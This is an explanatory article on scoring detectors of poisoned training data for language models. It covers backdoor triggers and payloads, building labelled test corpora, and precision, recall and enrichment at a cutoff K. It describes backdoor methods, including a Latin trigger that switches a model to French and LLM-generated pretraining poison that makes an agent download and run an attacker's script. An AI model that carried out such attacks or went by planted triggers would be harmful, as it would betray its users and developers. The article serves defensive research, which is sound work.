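# Scoring the detection of poisoned training documents: precision and recall at K, false positives and independent labels

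## What poisoned documents are and what a detection pipeline returns

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Large language models are trained on large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page or contribute to a dataset might get text into a future model's training data. An attacker can use this to teach the model something its developer never intended. A detection pipeline is a program, or a chain of programs, that searches a training corpus for the planted texts. Researchers score these pipelines on corpora where they planted the poisoned documents themselves, so they know which ones the pipeline should find.

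Much of this research concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour, called the payload, that a model shows only when a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in its input. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds in its glossary of attacks on machine learning that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because a common one would disturb the model's ordinary work and make users suspicious. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so the usual evaluations can miss the backdoor.

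*Gaperon* (2025) describes a harmless example, a family of English-French language models that their own developers poisoned so that other researchers could practise on them. The trigger is three Latin words, which Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) give in *LLM Forensics* as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". When they end an English prompt, the model continues in French, which the largest version did in 99.3% of tests. The developers planted 25,600 documents to teach this, and another 25,600 for a second trigger that switches the model to German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) prints one of the documents for the French trigger, an English notice about a meeting for broadband providers that runs into a list of organisations. The trigger appears in the middle of the list, which then continues in French with "écoles" and "bibliothèques".

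That notice is a poisoned document, a training text that someone planted to make a model learn a behaviour its developer did not intend. In Gaperon, the developers acted as the attacker. A clean document is any document in the test corpus that the evaluator did not plant. Evaluators assume that clean documents are harmless but rarely prove it, and they could hardly do so for web text.

Poisoned documents can look quite different from one another. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built each one from the opening of an ordinary document, up to 1,000 characters long, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. A person would spot one at a glance, but the French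 notice looks like a clumsy bilingual web page, and attackers who target programming assistants plant code that runs correctly but contains a security hole. A detector's score therefore applies only to the kind of poison it was tested on.

### Screening, tracing, ranking and flagging

Screening methods search a corpus before anyone has reported a problem, while tracing methods start from a bad output and look for the documents that caused it. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a screening method that filters a dataset before a developer uses it to fine-tune a model, which means training the model further on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. CodeTracer, which Gao, Quan and colleagues present in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), is a tracing method. When a user reports insecure code that a programming assistant wrote, CodeTracer works back from that code and the user's prompt to the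 training examples behind them.

Some methods fall between tracing and screening. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. It needs a few examples of unsafe text to search with, which may come from user reports or from reading a small part of the corpus. In their tests on jailbreaking data (training examples that teach a model to comply with harmful requests), they ran an automatic safety classifier over more than 40,000 training samples, had people check the candidates (fewer than 200), and used the confirmed ones as the query. Tracers and methods with a seed set like this one start with information about roughly what the payload looks like. Screeners have to find the payload without that information, so recall from a tracing test is poor evidence about screening.

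Detectors also differ in what they return. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) defines a detector as two functions in sequence. The first computes a measurement for each training sample that should differ between poisoned and clean samples, and the second turns that measurement into a yes or no. A ranking detector scores every document, sorts the corpus by score, and leaves the user to decide how far down the list to read. A flagging detector returns only a set of suspected documents.

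A ranking can be turned into flags by choosing a cutoff. Pan and colleagues remove a fixed number of documents from the top, while *GradSentry* sets a threshold based on how scores are spread across the dataset. Flags alone cannot be turned back into a ranking, because they do not order the documents. Some pipelines both rank and flag. CodeTracer first ranks every training example by its similarity to the reported code and keeps the top of the list, and then a language model labels each example that was kept. The pipeline therefore cannot find any poisoned example that the ranking stage drops.

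### The signals detectors use

Each training document changes a model's parameters slightly, and the document's gradient describes that change. Influence scores estimate how much a document contributed to a particular output. Pan and colleagues approximate this by checking whether a document's gradient points the same way as the gradient of known unsafe text. This signal weakens when the unsafe text is long and most of its words are harmless. *GradSentry* measures how evenly each document's gradient spreads over different directions, which requires no examples of unsafe text. It reports that the gradients of poisoned samples spread more evenly than those of clean ones.

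Other detectors compare internal activations, the numbers a model computes on its way from input to output. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) take the activations at the end of a prompt and add a gradient that describes how those activations would have to change to start the response. They then rank training examples by their similarity to the bad output on this combined measure. In their backdoor test on the model Llama-2-7B, the ten highest-ranked examples were all poisoned, compared with about one in eight for the best purely gradient-based method. The gap is large, but they were testing their own method on a fine-tuning set they had assembled.

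To find poison by clustering, the defender trains a model on the suspect corpus, runs the documents through it, and checks whether a small cluster of activations is separate from the rest. Activation clustering and spectral signatures are the standard methods of this kind. Qi and colleagues point out that the separation weakens when only a small share of the data is poisoned, and that an attacker can deliberately suppress it. Their experiments used images and malware, so they don't show how far this applies to text.

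The last approach is to have a language model read the documents. CodeTracer gives the model a summary of the unsafe behaviour and one training file, and the model answers whether the file expresses the same behaviour. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does much the same for texts in a database that a model consults while answering. The poison is planted in a different place, but the result is the same kind of yes-or-no label. Reading every document in a corpus of millions takes too much compute, so both systems first retrieve a short list. Off-the-shelf moderation classifiers also read text, but they detect only fixed categories of harm, and a broadband notice that drifts into French fits none of them.

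### Reading the rates off a two-by-two table

Four counts describe a detector's results, whatever signal it uses to flag documents. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents, 10 of them poisoned, and the detector flags 20, of which 8 are poisoned.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) | 20 |
| Unflagged | 2 (false negatives) | 978 (true negatives) | 980 |
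| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, is 8/20, or 40% (top row). Recall, the share of poisoned documents that the detector flagged, is 8/10, or 80% (first column). The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of clean documents that the detector flagged, is 12/990, or about 1.2% (second column). The same 12 false positives make up 60% of the flagged documents but only about 1.2% of the clean ones, so a detector can look much better or worse depending on which figure a paper reports first.

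Papers use several names for these quantities. Qi and colleagues report a true-positive rate, which is the same fraction that Pan and colleagues define as recall. Gao and colleagues report the false-negative rate, which is 1 minus recall. Other papers use the terms false acceptance and false rejection. If accepting a document means letting it into training, a false acceptance is a poisoned document that the filter let through and a false rejection is a clean document that it removed. The two terms swap meanings if a paper uses "accept" to mean "accept as poisoned".

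| Rate | In the example | Other names | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40% | Positive predictive value | 1 − false discovery rate |
| Recall | 80% | True-positive rate, sensitivity | 1 − false-negative rate, or 1 − false acceptance rate |
| False-positive rate | 1.2% | False rejection rate, fall-out | 1 − specificity |

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged documents that are clean. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, but here it is 60%, about fifty times as large. A reader can't calculate precision from the true-positive and false-positive rates alone. They also need to know how many documents are poisoned and how many are clean, to turn the rates back into counts (80% of 10 and 1.2% of 990).

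### Finding documents and judging models

Related work tests whether a finished model contains a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who has the model but none of its training data, perhaps because the attacker deleted the poisoned part or because the model came from an open release. Such an audit returns a verdict on the model, sometimes with a guess at the trigger, so evaluating it requires a collection of poisoned and clean models. Trigger-in-the-Haystack, a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues proposed, has a suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that the text will include memorised poison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model whose backdoor concerned Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. That number indicates how readily the model's output reveals the backdoor, so it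 does not belong in a two-by-two table of documents.

The two questions can also have different answers for the same corpus. The training data of Apertus, another family of language models, includes 50 deliberately poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, that are meant to make the model respond in German. Antoun and colleagues found in early tests that the trigger did not work reliably on the released models, probably because there were too few examples. A document detector that found all of those conversations would have perfect recall, and an auditor who declared the model free of a working backdoor might well be right too.

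Poison is also very rare in these corpora, which limits the measures that make sense. Gao and colleagues plant 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones by default. A program that flags nothing would label 99.975% of that corpus correctly, so accuracy, one of the measures they report, hardly differs between a good detector and a useless one. Pan and colleagues put their share of injected unsafe data below 0.025%, but the counts they list (97 unsafe samples in a training set of about 41,800) give roughly 0.23%, which is still rare but about ten times the stated limit. The shares can be even smaller in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The Latin trigger words made up about 0.00005% of the tokens used to train the largest Gaperon model.

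Overall accuracy is a sensible summary for ordinary classification, such as sorting photographs into cats and dogs, because each class usually has a fair number of examples. Finding poisoned documents is more like searching a library, where nearly everything is irrelevant to the search. The useful measures are how much of the returned list is relevant and how much of the relevant material the list contains. Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, worked out how to measure this in experiments that began in the 1950s. He took a fixed collection and a set of queries, listed in advance the documents that the search should return, and counted how many it did. Scoring a poison detector follows the same plan, with the planted documents in place of the relevant ones.

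Unlike someone searching the web, who can stop at the first good answer, someone cleaning a corpus has to find nearly all the poisoned documents, because about 250 were enough to backdoor every model Souly and colleagues trained from scratch.

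## Building a labelled test corpus

To score a detector, an evaluator needs a corpus and a reliable list of the poisoned documents in it. Building this labelled corpus means deciding what counts as a single item, inserting the poison, keeping the labels correct while the text passes through a training pipeline, choosing the clean documents, and holding some data back for the final test. The same detector can score differently depending on how each step is done.

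### What counts as one item

The unit of scoring is whatever receives one label and one verdict from the detector. In pretraining this is usually a document, and in fine-tuning it is an example, typically a prompt with its response. Some detectors cut long documents into chunks and classify each chunk separately. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model looks up texts in a database before it answers, the unit can also be the whole set of texts retrieved for one question.

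Take the detector from the two-by-two table, which flagged 20 of 1,000 documents, 8 of them poisoned. Suppose that each document has five chunks, that the planted text always fits in one chunk, and that the detector flagged a single chunk in each of the 20 documents. In two of the 8 poisoned documents it picked a harmless chunk. Suppose also that the documents form 200 retrieved sets of five, that the ten poisoned documents make up two of those sets, and that one flagged document is enough to flag a set. If the 12 false positives lie in 12 different sets, the scores are:

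| Unit | Poisoned units | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 10 of 1,000 | 40% | 80% | 1.2% |
| Chunk, labelled by its own content | 10 of 5,000 | 30% | 60% | 0.28% |
| Chunk, labelled like its document | 50 of 5,000 | 40% | 16% | 0.24% |
| Retrieved set of five | 2 of 200 | 14% | 100% | 6.1% |

The detector flagged the same text every time, yet recall ranges from 16% to 100%. The 16% comes from giving all five chunks of a document the document's label, so four of every five chunks labelled "poisoned" are harmless text that a good detector should not flag.

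Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe TRACE, a detector for RAG systems, in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. TRACE looks for the words in each retrieved text that most influence the model's answer, and raises an alert when the same words recur across several texts. The alert applies to the whole retrieved set, not to individual documents. In the main tests, the system retrieved five texts per question, and the attacker had written five poisoned texts for each attacked question. With balanced settings, TRACE raised an alert for 88% of the attacked questions and 13% of the others.

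These rates depend heavily on the size of the set and how many of its texts are poisoned. When Chen and colleagues retrieved 10 texts instead of five, the false-positive rate rose to 58%, and with 20 texts it reached 85%, probably because ordinary words had more chances to recur. When only one of the five texts was poisoned, TRACE caught 10% of the attacks. Even a detector that judged every text separately would show some of the rise in false positives. If it flags each clean text with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, it flags at least one text in a clean set of n with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1.2%, that gives 5.9% for sets of five and 21% for sets of 20, so a false-positive rate for sets is not comparable with one for documents.

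Retrieved sets also need their own labelling rule. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) pair each question with one source document and label the test case poisoned if they altered that document, whether or not the system retrieved it. They count a miss against their detector even when the altered text never reached it, so they describe their recall as a lower bound.

Document labels can also be too coarse. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, point out that the harmful part may be one short claim or hidden instruction inside a useful passage, and that deleting the passage throws away the rest. They measure how much the characters a method marks overlap with those the attacker planted, and how much harmless text it also marks.

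The document is usually the sensible unit for cleaning a training corpus, because the developer will remove whole documents. A detector that scores chunks then needs a rule for combining their scores. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) gives each document the score of its highest-scoring chunk. This is simple, but it favours long documents, which have more chunks and so more chances of a high score.

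### Planting the poison and recording it

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to produce varied poison at scale. The researchers wanted to backdoor a model that runs commands on a user's computer, so that it would download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path containing "anthropic" came up. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list 20 technical domains, 500 topics in each, and up to 50 styles, such as changelogs, forum answers and manual pages. The same model then wrote each document from one topic and one style. Some documents are sample conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and others state the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a software fix. The researchers mixed these documents into FineWeb, a public corpus of web text, at shares between 0.0005% and 0.1%.

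The evaluator should label each poisoned document when planting it, because searching for the trigger later can mislabel documents. An innocent web page could include a path containing "anthropic", and the search would wrongly count it as poisoned. The search can also miss poisoned documents. In one *ToxScreen* attack, the trigger is "Joe Biden", but the poisoned training examples use only related phrases such as "POTUS Joe", so a search for the trigger would find none of them.

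A useful record holds, for each planted document:

- an identifier and a fingerprint of the exact text
- the attack family (attacks that plant poison in the same way), the trigger and the payload
- the model or template that wrote it, and the clean document it came from, if any
- the character positions of the planted text.

The label records only that somebody planted the document, which may have little effect on the model. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on several kinds of poisoned data meant to change the tone of its answers. The BadNets attack succeeded on 65% of triggered prompts, while the Sleeper attack, which uses a trigger like "2024", succeeded on 5%. A detector that relies on a document's effect on the model has much less to detect in the Sleeper data. It's therefore worth training a model on the corpus and reporting the attack success rate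 (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts that produce the planted behaviour, next to the detector's score. Li, Zhao and colleagues did this for the backdoor test in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. Their three poisoned models showed the behaviour on more than 99% of triggered prompts, and the clean versions never did.

The number of planted documents, M, limits how precisely a test can measure recall. Giri and colleagues had about 15 poisoned cases in each run. In one run their detector caught all of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 100%. In another it caught 40%, with an interval of 20% to 64%. With 100 planted documents, finding 80 would give an interval of roughly 71% to 87% by the same method. These intervals assume independent documents, so 100 near-copies from one template would measure recall much less precisely than 100 different documents.

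Planting more poison also raises its prevalence (the poisoned share of the corpus) unless the evaluator adds clean documents in proportion. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 100 poisoned documents need 99,900 clean ones. Most of the training mixtures in *ToxScreen* are 10% poisoned, which suits a benchmark of backdoored models but would inflate the precision of a document detector. The evaluator should also say whether prevalence is a share of documents or of tokens, because short poisoned documents make up a larger share of the documents than of the tokens.

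### Deduplication, splitting and packing

Training pipelines alter a corpus between collection and training, which can make the labels wrong. Deduplication, for example, removes near-identical documents. *DataDignity* does this with a Jaccard threshold of 0.85, where the Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of short text sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. If the poisoned documents were generated from a template, a filter like this could delete most of them. The labels would still list the deleted documents, and each would count as a miss for the detector. A poisoned document and a clean copy made for comparison may also be near-duplicates, in which case the filter deletes one of them.

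The easiest order is to deduplicate the corpus, assign identifiers and then plant the poisoned documents. An evaluator can then run the deduplication filter again to test whether the attack would survive it, and use the number of poisoned documents that remain as M.

Splitting documents into chunks can also separate or duplicate the planted text. Giri and colleagues use chunks of up to 512 tokens with an overlap of 50. In a long document, a boundary could leave the trigger in one chunk and the payload in the next, and the overlap could put the same trigger in two chunks. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents open with ordinary text, so if the chunks are small, the first one may be harmless. Recording the character positions of the planted text lets the evaluator label only the chunks that contain any of it as poisoned, and count two hits on the same planted text as one find.

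Developers also commonly pack several documents into each fixed-length training sequence. A detector that computes one gradient per sequence then combines the poisoned document's gradient with those of the other documents in the sequence. Suppose each sequence holds four documents and the detector flags exactly those sequences that contain one poisoned document. Its precision is 100% on sequences but 25% on documents. To score documents, the evaluator needs to either record which documents each sequence contains or run the detector on each document separately.

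### Choosing the clean documents

Randomly sampled clean documents are the easiest to collect, but they tend to make the poison easier to detect. Li, Zhao and colleagues used a method that ranked backdoor poison almost perfectly when it was mixed with examples sampled from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Their result would be stronger evidence if they had chosen some of the clean examples to resemble the poison.

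Writing style alone can separate poisoned inputs from clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) compares the two groups by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a set of tweets, the median was 59 for the poisoned inputs and 233 for the clean ones. A standard filter, which flags unusually high perplexity, caught none of the poisoned tweets at a false-positive rate of at most 5%. A randomly chosen poisoned tweet had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one only about 10% of the time, so a filter for unusually low perplexity would have ordered about 90% of such pairs correctly without any information about the trigger. On exam questions the gap was much smaller, and the low-perplexity filter would have ordered about 59% of pairs correctly.

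The corpus that Hu and colleagues built may contain a similar shortcut, since Claude wrote the poison and people presumably wrote most of the surrounding web text. The evaluator can remove it by having the same model write harmless documents on the same topics and in the same styles.

Hard negatives are clean documents that share the poison's topic, wording or format. For the file-path attack, these could be ordinary notes about software fixes, or installation guides that tell the reader to download and run a legitimate script. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on 17 hard negatives. Each was a retrieved set in which at least three clean texts supported the same correct answer, so important words recurred without any poisoning. The false-positive rate was 39%, compared with 13% on 257 ordinary questions. The increase is large, though 17 questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

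#### Anti-documents in DataDignity

*DataDignity* has a particularly careful design for hard negatives, although it concerns source attribution, not poison. The task is to find the training document that supplied the fact in a model's answer. Language models wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that do not exist, and the researchers continued training nine open models on these articles. They then asked the models about the articles, using questions that were not in the training data.

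Each article has an anti-document, which keeps the topic, the name, the style and much of the wording but deletes or changes the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that only matches topics, rather than finding the real source, will wrongly rank the anti-document highly. The benchmark also contains paraphrases and rewrites that keep the facts, and these count as correct finds.

The researchers asked the questions under five conditions: plainly, with many content words swapped for unrelated ones, inside a role-play, surrounded by filler, and indirectly. Averaged over the nine models and five conditions, Recall@10 was 52.2% for a scorer they trained and 37.3% for the strongest text-search baseline. The trained scorer reached 77.2% on plain questions but only 17.7% on indirect ones. The summary on Microsoft's website gives 35.0% for the strongest baseline and has seven baselines,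 while the full paper has eleven.

Recall@10 in this benchmark is the share of questions for which at least one correct version of the source appears in the top ten results. Recall for poison counts every planted document, so a high score is harder to reach when there are many. The scorer was also trained on anti-documents for other articles, whereas most of the baselines were off-the-shelf search tools, so some of its lead may come from prior exposure to this kind of distractor.

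For poison, the counterpart of an anti-document would keep the trigger and the surrounding text but replace the payload with an ordinary continuation. A model that trains on many of these documents may learn that ordinary text usually follows the trigger, so the evaluator should measure the attack success rate again after adding them.

#### Matched clean documents

Inserting text into a document can leave traces of its own, such as an abrupt change of subject. Matched clean documents control for this by including the same kind of insertion, with harmless substitutes for the trigger and payload. If a poisoned note claims that a path containing "anthropic" calls for the attacker's script, a matched note could claim that a path containing "northwind" calls for a check of disk space.

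*ToxScreen* comes close to this with one of its triggers, adding "the year is 2027" to poisoned prompts and "the year is 2026" to their clean counterparts. A detector that only notices a stray sentence about the year would flag both. For the paper's other inserted triggers, the clean counterpart is the same instruction with nothing added, so a detector could tell them apart just by noticing the insertion.

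Giri and colleagues' detector caught every case where the attacker had appended an instruction to override the source, but none where the attacker had swapped names or numbers in place. This suggests that detection can depend heavily on insertions, so comparing a detector's scores on poisoned and matched documents can help show what it responds to.

Matched documents count as clean only loosely, because the evaluator planted them too. Both the record and the results should list them as a separate class, because their share of the corpus is artificial. Most of the corpus should still be ordinary text, and another corpus with no poison is useful for counting false alarms.

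### Separating development and test data

Developers need separate sets of labelled data to tune a detector and to test it. Each attack family, trigger and generator (the model or template that wrote the poison) should appear in only one of the two sets. If the documents are split at random, those from one template can end up in both sets, and the detector can then do well by recognising the template.

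Attack family probably matters most. The detector that Giri and colleagues tested had 100% recall on appended instructions, 53% on appended contradictions, 20% on subtle changes of wording and 0% on swapped names and numbers. Someone who tuned and tested only on appended instructions would have reported perfect recall.

Testing on new triggers shows whether the detector has only memorised a string. Hu and colleagues tested their backdoor with file paths, topics and styles that never occurred in the poison, and an evaluator can split documents the same way. Testing on new generators shows whether the detector has only learned one model's prose. Holding out one factor at a time shows which one lowers the score, and a final test that holds out all three is closest to the conditions an unknown attacker would create.

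Related documents have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. *DataDignity* uses 80% of its article identifiers to train the attribution methods and 20% to test them, and every version of an article keeps the same identifier. A poisoned document and its matched clean partner should likewise stay together.

Developers should also fix all settings before the test. Chen and colleagues report detection rates above 90% for nearly all models with one pair of thresholds, and an overall false-positive rate below 10% with a different pair. Their balanced setting, which averaged 88% detection and 13% false positives, more fairly describes a single working detector. Giri and colleagues calibrate their threshold on clean data kept separate from the test cases.

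Ideally, someone other than the detector's developers holds the test labels. The developers submit a ranking or a set of flags and receive a score. The label holder should limit the number of submissions, because each score reveals a little about the labels, and should remove hints such as file names, dates and the order of the documents. If the detector uses a language model to read documents, a public test set is also less reliable, because the model may have been trained on the same poison or a description of it. Developers who have to score their own detector can at least freeze the code before they look at the labels.

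### Labelled corpora already available

Public resources differ in what they label, and several that sound suitable do not label poisoned training documents at all.

| Resource | Labelled item | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorLLM* | Prompt with its response | Clean or backdoored |
| *ToxScreen* | Model | Backdoored or clean, and the planted trigger |
| *DataDignity* | Fabricated article | Whether it supports a given answer |
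| Giri and colleagues | Short text in a RAG database | Original or altered, and the type of attack |

*BackdoorLLM* is the closest match for fine-tuning data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists it among the first benchmarks designed for backdoor attacks on large language models. Five of the eight attacks in *BackdoorLLM* poison the training data. The other three alter the model's weights, its internal activations or the reasoning examples in a prompt, so they leave no poisoned documents to find.

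*DATE-LM* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Its tasks are selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and finding the sources of facts, with no backdoor task. It includes simple text-search baselines and reports that no single method did best on every task. A good result on *DATE-LM* is a reason to try a method on poisoned documents, but it doesn't measure the method's recall on them.

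Evaluators can fill some of the gaps with released code. Li, Zhao and colleagues published their code for fine-tuning data, and Giri and colleagues released their attack generator. For pretraining, Hu and colleagues released the code for their file-path attack. An evaluator who builds a corpus from that code still has to add hard negatives and matched clean documents, and record every planted document.

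## Computing precision and recall at a cutoff K

A ranking detector needs a cutoff K before its precision and recall can be computed. The top K documents on its list count as flagged, and the results then fit into the same two-by-two table as a flagging detector's.

If h of the M planted documents appear in the top K (the hits), precision at K (P@K) and recall at K (R@K) are:

P@K = h / K

R@K = h / M

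Since both formulas contain the same h, it follows that

K × P@K = M × R@K

A reader can use this identity to check a published result. If a paper reports a P@100 of 15% on a corpus with 20 planted documents, the top 100 must contain 15 of them, so R@100 must be 75%. If the paper reports a different recall, either the reader has misunderstood K, M or the unit of scoring, or the paper contains a mistake.

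### A ranking worked by hand

Suppose a detector ranks a corpus of N = 1,000 documents. The eight poisoned documents are at ranks 1, 2, 5, 9, 14, 40, 300 and 900.

| K | Hits | P@K | R@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 6 | 12% | 75% |
| 300 | 7 | 2.3% | 87.5% |
| 900 | 8 | 0.9% | 100% |

Recall can only rise as K grows. Precision tends to fall, but it goes up whenever the next document is poisoned, as it does between K = 8 and K = 10. Neither measure depends on the order within the top K, so P@5 would still be 60% if the first three poisoned documents were at ranks 3, 4 and 5. (Average precision, a summary of the whole ranking, does take the order into account.)

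One row can be misleading about this detector. At K = 5 it looks precise but seems to miss most of the poison, while at K = 50 it finds most of the poison but 44 of the 50 documents are clean. After the first 50 documents, a reader would have to read 250 more to find the seventh poisoned document and another 600 to find the eighth and last.

### The highest possible scores

The top K cannot contain more than K poisoned documents, and it cannot contain more than the M that exist. The number of hits is therefore at most the smaller of the two, written min(K, M), which puts a ceiling on both scores:

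highest possible P@K = min(K, M) / K

highest possible R@K = min(K, M) / M

In the worked ranking, a perfect detector would have an R@5 of only 62.5%, because the top five can include only five of the eight poisoned documents. Its P@50 would be 16%, because only eight of the 50 documents could be poisoned. The actual P@50 of 12% is three-quarters of that maximum. At any K, dividing precision or recall by its maximum gives the same number, h / min(K, M), which is 60% at K = 5, 50% at K = 10 and 75% at K = 50.

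The highest possible P@K can be very low when poison is rare. On Gao and colleagues' corpus, a detector that ranked all 20 poisoned files first would have a P@100 of 20% and a P@1,000 of 2%.

When K equals M, both formulas divide by the same number, so precision and recall are equal and both can reach 100%. A clean document takes the place of each poisoned document missing from the top M, so there are as many false positives as false negatives. The worked ranking has five of each at K = 8. Researchers who study search engines call this score R-precision. It is a convenient single number for a test corpus, but a developer can't use it to decide where to stop reading in a real corpus, where nobody knows M.

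#### The 60% precision in AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%. The method of the same name traces a bad answer to texts in the model's input, such as those that a RAG system looked up. It does not trace answers to training documents, but precision and recall are calculated the same way. It ranks the texts by the model's attention weights, which describe how strongly each part of the input feeds into the output, and returns the top five by default.

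The 60% comes from tests in which the attacker planted three texts for each question. At most three of the five returned texts can be planted ones, so 60% is the highest precision possible when five texts are returned. Returning only three could have raised it.

The rest of their results mostly fit the same explanation. The method returned five texts, so when another attack planted three, precision should have been 60% of recall. Recall was 99% and precision was 59%. When the attacker planted five texts, precision and recall were both 96% on one set of questions and 95% on another. When two planted texts were used together to spread false information, precision was 40% and recall 99%. Wang and colleagues also observe that planting more texts raises precision and lowers recall, and they attribute the lower recall to the fixed number of texts returned.

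The identity also reveals a probable mistake. In a comparison of 12 language models, with three planted texts per question and five texts returned, 11 rows have a precision equal to 60% of the recall, after rounding. The row for Qwen-2.5-7B has a precision of 65% and a recall of 89%, which is impossible with those numbers of texts. The same model has the same two scores in a separate test of prompt injection (hiding instructions in a text for the model to follow), so somebody may have copied the row into the wrong table.

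Other differences between precision and recall arise because one insertion can produce more than one malicious passage. In one prompt-injection test, the researchers inserted an instruction five times into a long text and returned five passages, yet precision was 99% and recall only 81%. By the identity, there were on average about 5 × 0.99 / 0.81 = 6.1 malicious passages. The researchers had cut the text into 100-word passages and labelled a passage malicious if it overlapped with an inserted instruction, so an instruction that crossed a boundary produced two malicious passages. With three insertions on the same questions, precision was 69% and recall 93%, which implies about 3.7 malicious passages. Both tests give roughly 1.2 malicious passages per insertion. The ceiling on precision in the second test was therefore about 74%, not the 60% that a reader would get by setting M to the number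 of insertions.

### Chance and enrichment

A detector should at least do better than a random ranking. In a random ranking, each document in the top K is poisoned with probability M/N, so the expected precision is M/N, the fraction of the corpus that is poisoned. Each poisoned document lands in the top K with probability K/N, so the expected recall is K/N. In the worked example, the expected precision for a random ranking is 0.8% at every cutoff, while the expected recall grows from 0.5% at K = 5 to 5% at K = 50.

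Enrichment is the observed precision divided by the chance precision. Dividing recall by chance recall gives the same number:

enrichment = P@K / (M/N) = R@K / (K/N)

| K | Highest possible P@K | Highest possible R@K | Chance R@K | Enrichment | Highest possible enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 62.5% | 0.5% | 75 | 125 |
| 10 | 80% | 100% | 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 50 | 16% | 100% | 5% | 15 | 20 |

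Enrichment helps the reader judge a precision that looks small. If 0.8% of the corpus is poisoned, a P@50 of 12% means that the reader finds poisoned documents 15 times as often as in a random sample. Enrichment cannot exceed N divided by the larger of K and M. In a corpus that is 10% poisoned, the limit is at most 10, whereas at a prevalence of 0.1% it could be as high as 1,000. Comparing the enrichment of two detectors therefore makes little sense unless they were tested on similar corpora with the same K.

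#### How many hits luck can produce

High enrichment can still be a matter of luck if it rests on one or two documents. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each number of hits when the ranking is random. It is the same calculation as drawing K balls from an urn without putting any back:

probability of exactly h hits = C(M, h) × C(N − M, K − h) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the selections with h poisoned and K − h clean documents, and the denominator counts all selections of K documents. To find the probability that a random selection does at least as well as a detector, the evaluator adds the probabilities for h, h + 1 and so on up to min(K, M).

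With 1,000 documents, eight of them poisoned, a random top 50 gives these results:

| Hits in the top 50 | P@50 | Enrichment | Probability of at least this many by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.5 | 34% |
| 2 | 4% | 5 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 6% | 7.5 | 0.55% |
| 6 | 12% | 15 | about 1 in 3.3 million |

About a third of random rankings would have at least one hit in the top 50, so a single hit there is weak evidence of detection, even though its enrichment is 2.5. The six hits in the worked example are almost certainly not luck. A random ranking would match or beat the three hits in the top five about once in 300,000 tries, and the six hits in the top 50 are even stronger evidence, although P@5 is five times as high as P@50.

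These probabilities assume that every order of the documents is equally likely, which is wrong if the poisoned documents are near-copies of each other. For example, a detector that measured only length would rank eight copies from one template next to each other. If the eight always occupy neighbouring ranks and the block's position is random, all eight land in the top 50 about 4% of the time, but the hypergeometric formula gives a probability of about 1 in 45 billion. The evaluator can count the copies from one template as a single find, or plant more varied documents.

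Beating chance is also a low standard, since a filter that reacts to some accidental feature of the poison would beat it too.

Because M is usually small, R@K can take only a few values (nine in the worked example), and unrelated rankings often get the same score. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (2023) gives a formula for the probability that two random rankings have the same recall at K. In the worked example, this probability is 86% at K = 10 and 52% at K = 50, mostly because neither ranking has a poisoned document in its top K. Detectors that work will tie less often, but equal recall is still weak evidence that two detectors are equally good.

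### Tied scores

Many detectors give the same score to several documents. A language model that answers yes or no produces only two scores, and documents made from the same template can get identical scores. If the cutoff falls inside a group of tied documents, precision and recall at K depend on how the sorting program happens to order them.

In an extreme case, a broken detector gives every document a score of zero. Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order. If the evaluator listed the eight planted documents first in the file, the top eight documents are then all poisoned, and the detector has a P@8 and an R@8 of 100%.

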